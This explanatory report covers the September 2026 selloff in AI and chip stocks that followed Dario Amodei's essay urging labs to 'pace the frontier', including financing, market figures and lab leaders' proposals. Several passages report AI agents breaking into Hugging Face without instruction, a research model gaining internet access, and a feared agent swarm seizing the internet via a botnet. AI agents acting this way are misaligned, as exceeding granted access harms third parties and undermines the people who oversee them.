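# The AI stock selloff of September 2026 and the lab leaders' risk warnings

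## What did the AI boom on the stock market rest on before September 2026?

On Monday 14 September 2026, shares in AI-linked companies fell around the world. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of rival companies had backed him. The Nasdaq 100, a US share index weighted towards technology companies, fell 1.2% in early trading to a six-week low, according to Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026).

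By September 2026, spending on AI had driven world markets to record highs. Much of that money passed between a fairly small group of companies that bought from each other and, increasingly, financed each other.

### Who pays whom

AI labs are companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training these models and running them for paying users takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Google DeepMind can use the data centres of its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the very large operators of data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI computing power and often borrow to build it. Both buy processors from Nvidia and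 AMD. The memory chips that work alongside those processors come from makers such as Micron in the United States and SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea.

The money that data centre owners spend on buildings and chips is called capital spending because it buys long-lived assets. The part spent on chips is revenue for chipmakers such as Nvidia. In the quarter it reported on 26 August 2026, Nvidia took in $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, and $89.0 billion of that came from its data centre business, as Estrada (2026) wrote in Fortune. Nvidia also forecast 70% sales growth for its 2028 financial year, which it can achieve only if its customers keep raising their budgets.

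Data centre owners also pay one another. In July Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company was short of computing power and would rent more from other companies. Alphabet had already agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use AI chips, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). Microsoft was renting even more, from the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. After Ashkenazi's remarks, CoreWeave's shares rose 4% and Nebius's rose 5%.

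### Spending plans in the summer of 2026

In late July, the usual estimate of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending was about $700 billion, according to 许 (Xu) in *黑色星期二！全球芯片股遭血洗，SK海力士重挫13%，AI回报成市场最大担心*, a market report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure. By 3 August, all four companies had published their second-quarter results, and their combined plans for the year had reached about $745 billion, according to CFi.CN's *北美云四巨头AI砸1700亿 云服务暴增利好科技股* (2026). They had spent more than $170 billion in the second quarter alone. Xu reported that Wall Street was forecasting that spending might pass $1 trillion in 2027, at least a third more than the plans for 2026.

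Alphabet's results show why investors had mixed feelings about such numbers. On 22 July the company raised its 2026 spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its earlier ceiling had been $190 billion, and analysts had expected about $186 billion on average, according to Sina Finance's *Alphabet再度上调资本支出指引 加速布局AI数据中心* (2026). Revenue from cloud services, the business that the spending was meant to serve, had risen 82% in a year to $24.8 billion, and customers had signed for another $514 billion of services that Alphabet had yet to deliver. Although the quarter was the most profitable in the company's history, the shares fell 4% in after-hours trading, and Xu put the eventual drop at more than 7%.

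The problem was Alphabet's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending), which had turned negative for the first time in the company's more than two decades on the stock market. Thomas Monteiro, an Investing.com analyst quoted by CBINEWS, saw the cloud figures as the clearest sign yet that the spending was paying off. But he added that Alphabet had become a regular borrower, so its returns on AI now had to exceed its rising borrowing costs.

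Share prices were vulnerable to disappointing news. In the spring, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that measures of share valuations remained high.

### Debt and circular financing

Until 2026 the hyperscalers borrowed much less than building on this scale would otherwise require, because they had strong cash flows. In the first half of that year, according to Xu, US companies with good credit ratings sold more than $1.2 trillion of bonds, and the hyperscalers sold about $200 billion of that. Lenders were already charging some borrowers high interest rates. Meta paid close to junk-bond rates on its latest funding for a $12 billion data centre in Texas. Oracle, a software and cloud company, announced $70 billion of data centre spending for the coming year, and the rating agency S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk.

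The Federal Reserve published a fuller count in November. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (樊 [Fan], *美联储重磅报告*, 2026). Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-year (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). They also had about $3 trillion of AI commitments, including leases and guarantees, that do not appear on balance sheets as debt (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

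Some of those guarantees are part of what critics call circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees the customer that buys its products. The best-known case is Nvidia's support for OpenAI. It began in September 2025 with a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling "never a commitment" by February 2026, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In late July 2026 the two companies were discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a campus in Ohio, with another $350 billion to finance chips, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. On 17 August Nvidia announced a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion, Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

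SB Energy, owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, will build and run the Ohio campus. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years according to Nvidia (2026), or 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Nvidia supports the cost of the land, power supply and building shells for roughly the first half of the site, invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy and becomes the site's only AI chip supplier.

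Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes it as backing the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia lists "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on residual value, meaning what the site is still worth later. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays. In return, Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and there could be several generations over 20 years.

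Critics worry that such deals create artificial demand for chips, a concern that Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, connected with the Ohio guarantee. Nvidia denies that the financing is circular, on the ground that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as far as it goes, but Nvidia also says that OpenAI needs a guarantor because the labs are growing faster than their credit can support and cannot finance such sites on their own. Some of Nvidia's future sales therefore depend on Nvidia's own credit. Nvidia adds that another tenant could take over the site if OpenAI left. This would help if OpenAI alone ran into trouble, but much less if demand for AI computing fell everywhere, because the other possible tenants would be cutting back too.

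Rising interest rates made all of this riskier. By late July the yield on 30-year US government bonds had stayed above 5% for weeks, its longest run since 2007. Investors also demanded more interest to lend to AI projects than to other sound companies. Xu put the extra yield over government bonds at about 1.21 percentage points for ten-year AI debt, compared with about 0.80 for highly rated company debt in general. On $10 billion of borrowing, that difference adds about $41 million a year in interest.

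Higher interest rates make a guarantee like Nvidia's riskier in two ways. They raise the tenant's borrowing costs, which makes missed payments more likely. They also lower the value of the building, which comes from rents far in the future. A dollar of rent due in ten years is worth 61 cents today at an interest rate of 5%, and 56 cents at 6%. A guarantor may therefore have to cover lost rent when the site has also lost value.

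### Share indexes and the July selloff

Accounts of AI shares often cite three American indexes. The Nasdaq 100 tracks the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares that trade there, so the two can rise or fall by different amounts on the same day. In reports, "the Nasdaq" alone usually refers to the Composite. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index tracks US-listed chip companies.

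The size of a fall also depends on when in the day it is measured. An index's intraday low, its lowest level during a trading session, can be far below its level at the close. On 29 July 2026 the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, rose by as much as 3.4% in early trading, then fell to 12.63% below the previous day's close, and finished the day down 5.98%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026). The Nasdaq 100's 1.2% fall on 14 September was measured in early trading. It took the index to a six-week low, which means the index had been lower around the start of August.

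That earlier weakness followed a rout in chip shares, which hit South Korea hardest because Samsung and SK Hynix dominate its market. The Kospi had already lost almost 9% on 13 July (Lee Yeon-woo, *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*, The Korea Times, 2026), and it fell even more on 28 July (Lee Hyo-jin, *'Black Tuesday'*, The Korea Times, 2026). The exchange halted trading for 20 minutes that morning, for the seventh time that year according to Yonhap's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

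| Date (2026) | Kospi at close | Kospi, change on day | SK Hynix | Samsung Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 6,806.93 | −8.95% | −15.37% | −10.7% |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | −10.84% | −14.65% | −13.39% |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | −5.98% | −9.61% | −5.23% |

The index lost about 24% between the last close before 13 July and the close on 29 July. Tokyo's Nikkei 225 and Taiwan's Taiex each fell about 4% on 28 July.

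Reports agreed on the main reasons but ranked them differently. Yonhap cited doubts about technology giants' heavy AI spending. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026), gave more weight to Chinese competition. CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker, had listed in Shanghai on 27 July, and its shares had jumped 466% in a day. The money it raised would help it expand and compete with Samsung and SK Hynix.

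Xu also cited the reports of Nvidia's talks with OpenAI, which had alarmed lenders. The price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years rose by about 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) during one session, the largest rise within a day since the contracts began trading actively the previous November. That brought the price to about 82 basis points, or about $82,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt.

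The Chinese threat looks like the weaker of these explanations. CXMT sold mainly standard memory, while its Korean rivals' profits were growing fastest in the specialised memory used with AI processors. Most analysts thought the market had overreacted to the listing. The Korean companies' business had not turned down either. SK Hynix reported a six-fold rise in profit, and its shares dropped nearly 13% during trading on 29 July because its earnings call did not reassure investors about shareholder returns, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026).

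The fall in Seoul on 28 July was steep partly for local reasons. On Wall Street the night before, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had lost 2.23% and the Nasdaq Composite only 0.2%. Foreign investors sold a net 4.98 trillion won ($3.41 billion) of shares in Seoul on the day of the fall, Lee Hyo-jin reported. Many small investors had also bought leveraged funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of a single share, in this case Samsung or SK Hynix. Xinhua reported that as prices dropped, forced sales of these holdings pushed the market down further. By then, South Korea's financial regulator was considering limiting such funds to 20% of a person's investments.

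## What did the heads of the AI labs warn of, and what did they propose?

In July, when chip shares fell sharply, mostly because of financial worries, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI capabilities might soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei signed it too. In September he used its central phrase in the essay that preceded the selloff, and he asked for more than the employees had.

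### From the July letter to the September essay

The employees were mainly concerned about the automation of AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation can speed up the development of the next. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a slowdown possible later, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

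The 1,171 names listed on the letter included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Fist and Khan later put the count above 1,300 in *should we pace ai self improvement* and noted that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the letter.

Many signatories had a mild slowdown in mind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their explanations in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who signed, wanted progress to slow temporarily, but to a rate still much faster than in summer 2026. Daniel Eth, who also writes on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the back.

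Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to attack it. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development, and quoted their companies' promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models' growth outpaced its safety procedures, and OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

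The pressure grew in the week before the essay. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, possibly together with other labs.

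### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He kept his long-held view that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it might leave it to authoritarian states. But his view of the right speed had changed. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast.

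Amodei's first reason was the concern raised in the July letter, which he said was now happening. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought companies should pursue this very carefully, "if at all", because AI could advance faster than their ability to understand and control what they were building.

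Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He argued that the damage had stayed small because the agents had limited abilities, and that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have done catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the potential harm to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

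The forecast assumes that capabilities keep accelerating, which follows from his first reason, and that agents stay as badly aligned with their developers' intentions as the ones in July. To support the second assumption, he pointed to similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. He presented the forecast as a worry and gave no probability, so investors could not turn it into an expected cost, but they could see that one of the best-informed people in the industry was considering a timescale of months.

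Amodei had seen little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, so he also had to explain why a slowdown would help now. He argued that the 2023 models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

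### The three steps

The first step is for every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Amodei gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. This access matters to the rest of the plan because rivals are unlikely to honour a slowdown if none of them can check what the others are doing.

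Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators permanent access, effective immediately. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies.

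In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The companies need government help to do this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver from US antitrust law, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quoted in August, had sketched a more formal version, in which an industry consortium with limited antitrust protection would fund outside testing and enforce coordinated delays.

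The third step depends entirely on governments. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, beginning with measures in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult. He did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

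None of this was a call to stop. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," Amodei wrote. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. In November he still held this position, setting out a plan for legislation and calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland (2026) noted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had gone further in August, arguing that the situation was already dangerous enough for a lab to stop its capabilities research even if no other lab did, partly because this would make it easier for the next lab to stop.

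### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis said

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (post reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He called the plan for independent evaluators "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same."

Altman had already gone further in an interview with Fortune on Friday 11 September, published the next day. Asked why he did not sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to work out a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen," and declined to give details of private discussions. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) also reports that he did not think the industry could "push much further on capabilities without making more progress on monitorability, alignment" and the ability to understand what a model is doing. Monitorability is how well people can follow a model's reasoning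 and actions.

Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. He called OpenAI's planned share listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. This was more concrete for investors than the talk of a pact, since a listing is one way for a lab to raise the money it spends on computing power.

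Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" on 12 September. Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more reserved, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". Hindustan Times reported his post on 13 September in *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

The four men agreed on a direction but differed a good deal in what they promised. Anthropic made a commitment that took effect at once, and OpenAI promised to match it but gave no date. Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything in their statements. One critic, Karpf (2026), pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing its own share listing.

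Altman soon sounded more impatient than Amodei on the second step. On 14 September, the day of the selloff, he said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane's remark suggests that Google DeepMind was more involved than Hassabis's cautious post implied.

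The lawsuit in Stan's title followed on 18 September. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as its acceptance. This overstates what the companies had settled by then, since nobody had published a limit, a start date or a penalty for not complying. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but it did so after one of its research models had gained limited internet access.

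### Did they warn of existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent harm to humanity's future. In coverage of the selloff, the phrase came from reporters. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that AI's "existential-risk debate" had hit stocks. Amodei used neither "existential risk" nor "extinction" when he set out his reasons and his three steps. His strongest wording was that a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage", and his example was a takeover of the internet, with the cost given in dollars.

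The most direct warning of extinction that week came from one of his employees, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In response to Coxon's resignation, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade.

Altman came closer to the subject than Amodei did in his essay. He told Fortune that AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible, and that a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome was not acceptable. In Shontell's later magazine piece, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), he argued that humanity could stay in control if the industry put safety ahead of speed and competition. Musk followed his three-word post by repeating, in Gibson's paraphrase, an old warning that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is a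 greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons. Hassabis gave no such warning in his quoted remarks.

The reporters' label had some basis, though. According to Shontell, Musk's estimates of the probability of doom from AI have ranged from 10% to 20%, and Amodei's from 10% to 25%. Such estimates are loose, because people mean different things by "doom" and rarely give a date, but they show that both men had taken the possibility seriously for years. The proposal to slow down was the news on 12 September, and Amodei based his case for it on nearer and smaller disasters than extinction.

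### What pacing would have meant for computing power

Investors had to estimate from these statements how many chips and data centres the labs would need. Labs use computing power to train models, serve paying users, and run research experiments and safety tests. The three steps would have affected these uses very differently.

The only firm commitment, to use outside evaluators, would hardly have changed demand. The evaluators' findings might lead a lab to hold a model back for longer, but the lab would still need its data centres in the meantime. The outline of the three steps also did not restrict sales of existing models.

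Limits on the rate of progress could have reduced demand, because they would apply to training and to the automated research that Amodei feared most. The size of the reduction would depend on the form of the limit, and Amodei's outline of the second step contained no number. thezvi discussed several options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One was to make labs devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, which would mostly redirect computing rather than reduce the total. Another was to require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, which could delay training runs and the purchases that go with them. The word "unchecked" in Amodei's second step suggests that a lab could keep advancing as long as its safety checks kept up.

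Even a mild limit could have sharply reduced orders for new equipment. If the labs had planned to double their computing capacity in one year, and an agreement spread that growth evenly over two, their capacity would still grow. But they would need only half as many new chips in the first year, not counting replacements for old ones.

Analysts disagreed about whether anything like this would happen. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that the labs had announced no moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. He thought either everyone would race ahead or everyone would agree to slow down. The technology analyst Dan Ives expected other developers, such as Meta, to use any slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, which would shift demand for computing power to other buyers. He also noted that China was not slowing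 down. Ives's argument works best if the two leading labs slow down alone. It fails for American rivals if the second step binds them too, and for Chinese rivals if the third step succeeds.

Taken literally, the promises made that weekend implied almost no immediate loss of demand, but the proposals could lead to a large one. The timing made that risk hard for chip investors to ignore. Nvidia's 2028 financial year, for which 70% growth was forecast, begins in early 2027. One extra year, counted from September 2026, would cover most of it, and two would cover all of it.

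## How far did AI stocks fall, and how fast did they recover?

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors had most of the weekend to think about it before the main stock exchanges opened. Selling began in Asia on Monday 14 September, then spread to Europe and New York. Chip shares fell steeply in all three regions. The broad American indexes fell much less and recovered part of their early losses by the close.

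### Asia

Nearly all of the Kospi's fall in Seoul came at the opening. The index opened 3.14% lower, reached its low of 6,654.82 (down 3.69%) in mid-morning and closed at 6,684.37, down 3.26%, according to *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026). SK Hynix lost 6.35% and Samsung Electronics 4.05%. A sharp move at the opening is normal after weekend news, because the week's first trades already reflect it. Seoul's opening prices also had to reflect Friday's US inflation figures, which came out after Korean trading had ended for the week.

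Foreign investors sold a net 3.29 trillion won ($2.4 billion) of Korean shares, and domestic institutions sold another 1.17 trillion won. Small investors bought a net 2.97 trillion won as prices fell, whereas in July forced sales from their leveraged funds had made the Korean rout worse. Smaller companies and the largest banks did better than the headline index. The Kosdaq, Seoul's market for smaller companies, lost 1.69%, and the four largest banking groups gained between 1.5% and 5%.

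Korean shares had started to fall before Amodei wrote anything. The Kospi had climbed back above 7,000 the previous week and then dropped 1.76% on Friday 11 September, as 성 (Seong) (2026) reported in *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'*. The index lost about 349 points over Friday and Monday, about 124 of them on Friday. An analyst at Daishin Securities told Seong that Monday was the fourth session in a row in which foreigners sold more than they bought.

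Tokyo's fall was smaller and partly reversed within the day. The Nikkei 225 was down about 2% in the morning but closed down 0.81% at 63,492.99, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026). This was still its lowest close since 30 July. The broader Topix rose 0.74% the same day. The Nikkei gives the most weight to shares with high prices, several of which belong to AI-related companies, while the Topix weights companies by market value and includes many more banks and domestic businesses.

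SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, had one of the steepest share price falls of any large company. Its shares fell more than 10% according to Xinhua, and 13% according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Analysts linked the fall to Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. That was bad news for OpenAI's shareholders even if demand for chips held up, so SoftBank's fall is a poor measure of how much investors feared a slowdown.

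Losses varied among other Asian suppliers. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of memory chips, lost 9.8% and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron lost 3.7%, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). These may not be closing figures, because the losses the article gave for Samsung and SK Hynix were smaller than those at the Seoul close. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, lost only 1.2%.

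### Europe

European investors sold the same kinds of companies. The News International reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, fell 6%. AT&S, which makes circuit boards and the base layers that chips sit on, was down more than 8% in Vienna in the afternoon. The Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area, closed 1.0% lower, according to headlines published with trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

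ASML's shares also trade in New York, where they lost more than 7%. This differs from the Amsterdam figure because each compares Monday's close with Friday's on its own exchange, and New York trades for several hours after Amsterdam has shut.

### New York

The Nasdaq rose 0.96% on Friday but was trading 1.52% lower before Monday's opening bell, according to StockAnalysis.com's *Market Bullets* (2026). Onvista's *KI-Sorgen belasten Wall Street* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.24% at 29,004 half an hour into the session. This matches the 1.2% fall to a six-week low that Reuters described.

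Shares then made a "significant recovery attempt", according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 won back about a third of its early loss. It closed at 29,127.16, down 0.82%, according to onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), which attributed the recovery to a modest easing of oil prices. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 26,186.41, down 0.56%. It had gained more than that on Friday, so it ended Monday above Thursday's close.

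Newspapers that printed the Nasdaq 100's early figure reported a fall in technology shares about twice as large as the Nasdaq Composite's fall at the close.

The recovery hardly extended to chip stocks. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down almost 6% in early trading and closed down 5.86%, according to *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Every company in the index fell.

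The biggest losers were suppliers little known to the general public. Teradyne, which makes machines for testing chips, lost 13.30%. Coherent, which makes lasers and optical parts for data centre networks, lost 12.73%, and Astera Labs, whose chips connect the processors inside AI servers, lost 11.74%. Lam Research and Applied Materials, which sell manufacturing equipment to chipmakers, lost more than 8% and more than 7% respectively. Skyworks, best known for the radio chips in mobile phones, fell 10.29%. Unless Skyworks had troubles of its own that day, investors were selling chip shares in general, not only those that depend on AI.

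Nvidia fell comparatively little, losing 3.3% according to The News International and 3.4% according to trend.at. AMD lost 4%. Among the memory and storage companies, Micron fell 5.25%, Sandisk 4.98%, Western Digital 4.53% and Seagate 2.97%.

These large losses in one industry moved the broad indexes only slightly because other large companies rose. Eight of the eleven S&P 500 sectors fell, with technology down 1.67%, but communication services rose 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). That sector includes Alphabet and Meta, two of the chipmakers' biggest customers, and Roytburg noted that both gained, as did Microsoft. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12% and 14%.

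| Index or share, 14 September 2026 | During trading | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| Kospi (Seoul) | −3.69% (low) | −3.26% (6,684.37) |
| SK Hynix | n/a | −6.35% |
| Samsung Electronics | n/a | −4.05% |
| Nikkei 225 (Tokyo) | about −2% (morning) | −0.81% (63,492.99) |
| SoftBank | n/a | about −13% |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | n/a | −1.0% |
| ASML (Europe) | n/a | −6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.24% (half an hour after opening) | −0.82% (29,127.16) |
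| Nasdaq Composite | n/a | −0.56% (26,186.41) |
| S&P 500 | −0.52% (half an hour after opening) | −0.48% (about 7,620) |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% (early) | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | n/a | −3.3% or −3.4% |
| Micron | n/a | −5.25% |
| Arm | n/a | −9.74% |
| Teradyne | n/a | −13.30% |

The outlets' figures differ only slightly, except on SoftBank's loss. Xinhua reported an S&P 500 close of 7,619.98, while the German-language reports gave 7,619.88. News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls as AI Slowdown Fears Hit SoftBank and Chip Shares* put the Nikkei's close at 63,499, about six points above Xinhua's figure. Such differences usually come from rounding, or from a reporter taking a price moments before the exchange publishes its official close.

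### The rest of September

Korean stocks barely moved on Tuesday morning, although American chip shares had just lost almost 6%. At 11:20 the Kospi stood at 6,684.32, practically unchanged from Monday's close, with Samsung up 0.5% and SK Hynix up 0.82%, according to The Korea Times' *Stocks flat late Tuesday morning as investors digest warnings from AI execs* (2026). The Korean market had already fallen on Monday, before New York opened, so the two markets were largely responding to the same news at different hours.

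The Kospi still ended Tuesday a little lower, its fourth straight daily loss. On Wednesday 16 September it closed sharply higher as investors bought large technology and chip shares that now looked cheap, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026). These buyers may have had no new information about AI and simply believed that Monday's sellers had gone too far. The rise came before the US Federal Reserve announced its interest rate decision that day, so relief about the decision cannot explain it.

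The rebound paused on Thursday 17 September and resumed on Friday. The Kospi closed at about 7,007 on Monday 21 September, roughly 1.4% above its level of 11 September, so it had recovered its losses within five trading days of the selloff.

American AI shares rallied strongly that same Monday. As a result, the Kospi opened 2.2% higher on Tuesday 22 September, but it lost nearly all of the gain and closed up 0.15% at 7,017.91 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market*). The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks edge up on chip gains amid renewed AI optimism* (2026) attributed the day's rise to chip shares. This was only partly right, because Samsung gained 0.91% but SK Hynix lost 1.5%.

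Foreign investors returned cautiously. On 22 September they bought a net 85.1 billion won of Korean shares, less than 3% of what they had sold on 14 September.

The American rally came a day after OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, which was closer to an actual slowdown than anything in Amodei's essay. Investors may not have known about the pause, because OpenAI's full account of it appeared only later. If they did know, a temporary pause at one lab worried them less than a general proposal had a week earlier.

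After Monday's fall, the Nasdaq 100 needed to rise only 0.83% to return to its close of about 29,368 on Friday 11 September, less than the Nasdaq had gained that day. The Nasdaq 100 was above that level by mid-October at the latest. A market summary published with 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) gave its close as 29,615.60, even after a fall of more than 1%.

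Chip shares needed much larger gains to recover. To return to their levels of 11 September, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had to rise 6.2% and Teradyne 15.3%. These figures are larger than the percentage falls because the gains start from a lower base. The index rose in the second half of September, but 24/7 Wall St. said its drop on 15 October wiped out nearly a month of gains.

Korean shares kept rising until Wednesday 23 September, when the market closed for the Chuseok holiday. On Monday 28 September, the first day back, the Kospi fell by more than 2.5% as investors took profits on large technology shares, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks sink over 2.5% on chip losses* (2026). This fall was more than three-quarters as large in percentage terms as the one on 14 September, and it happened without a warning from the head of an AI lab.

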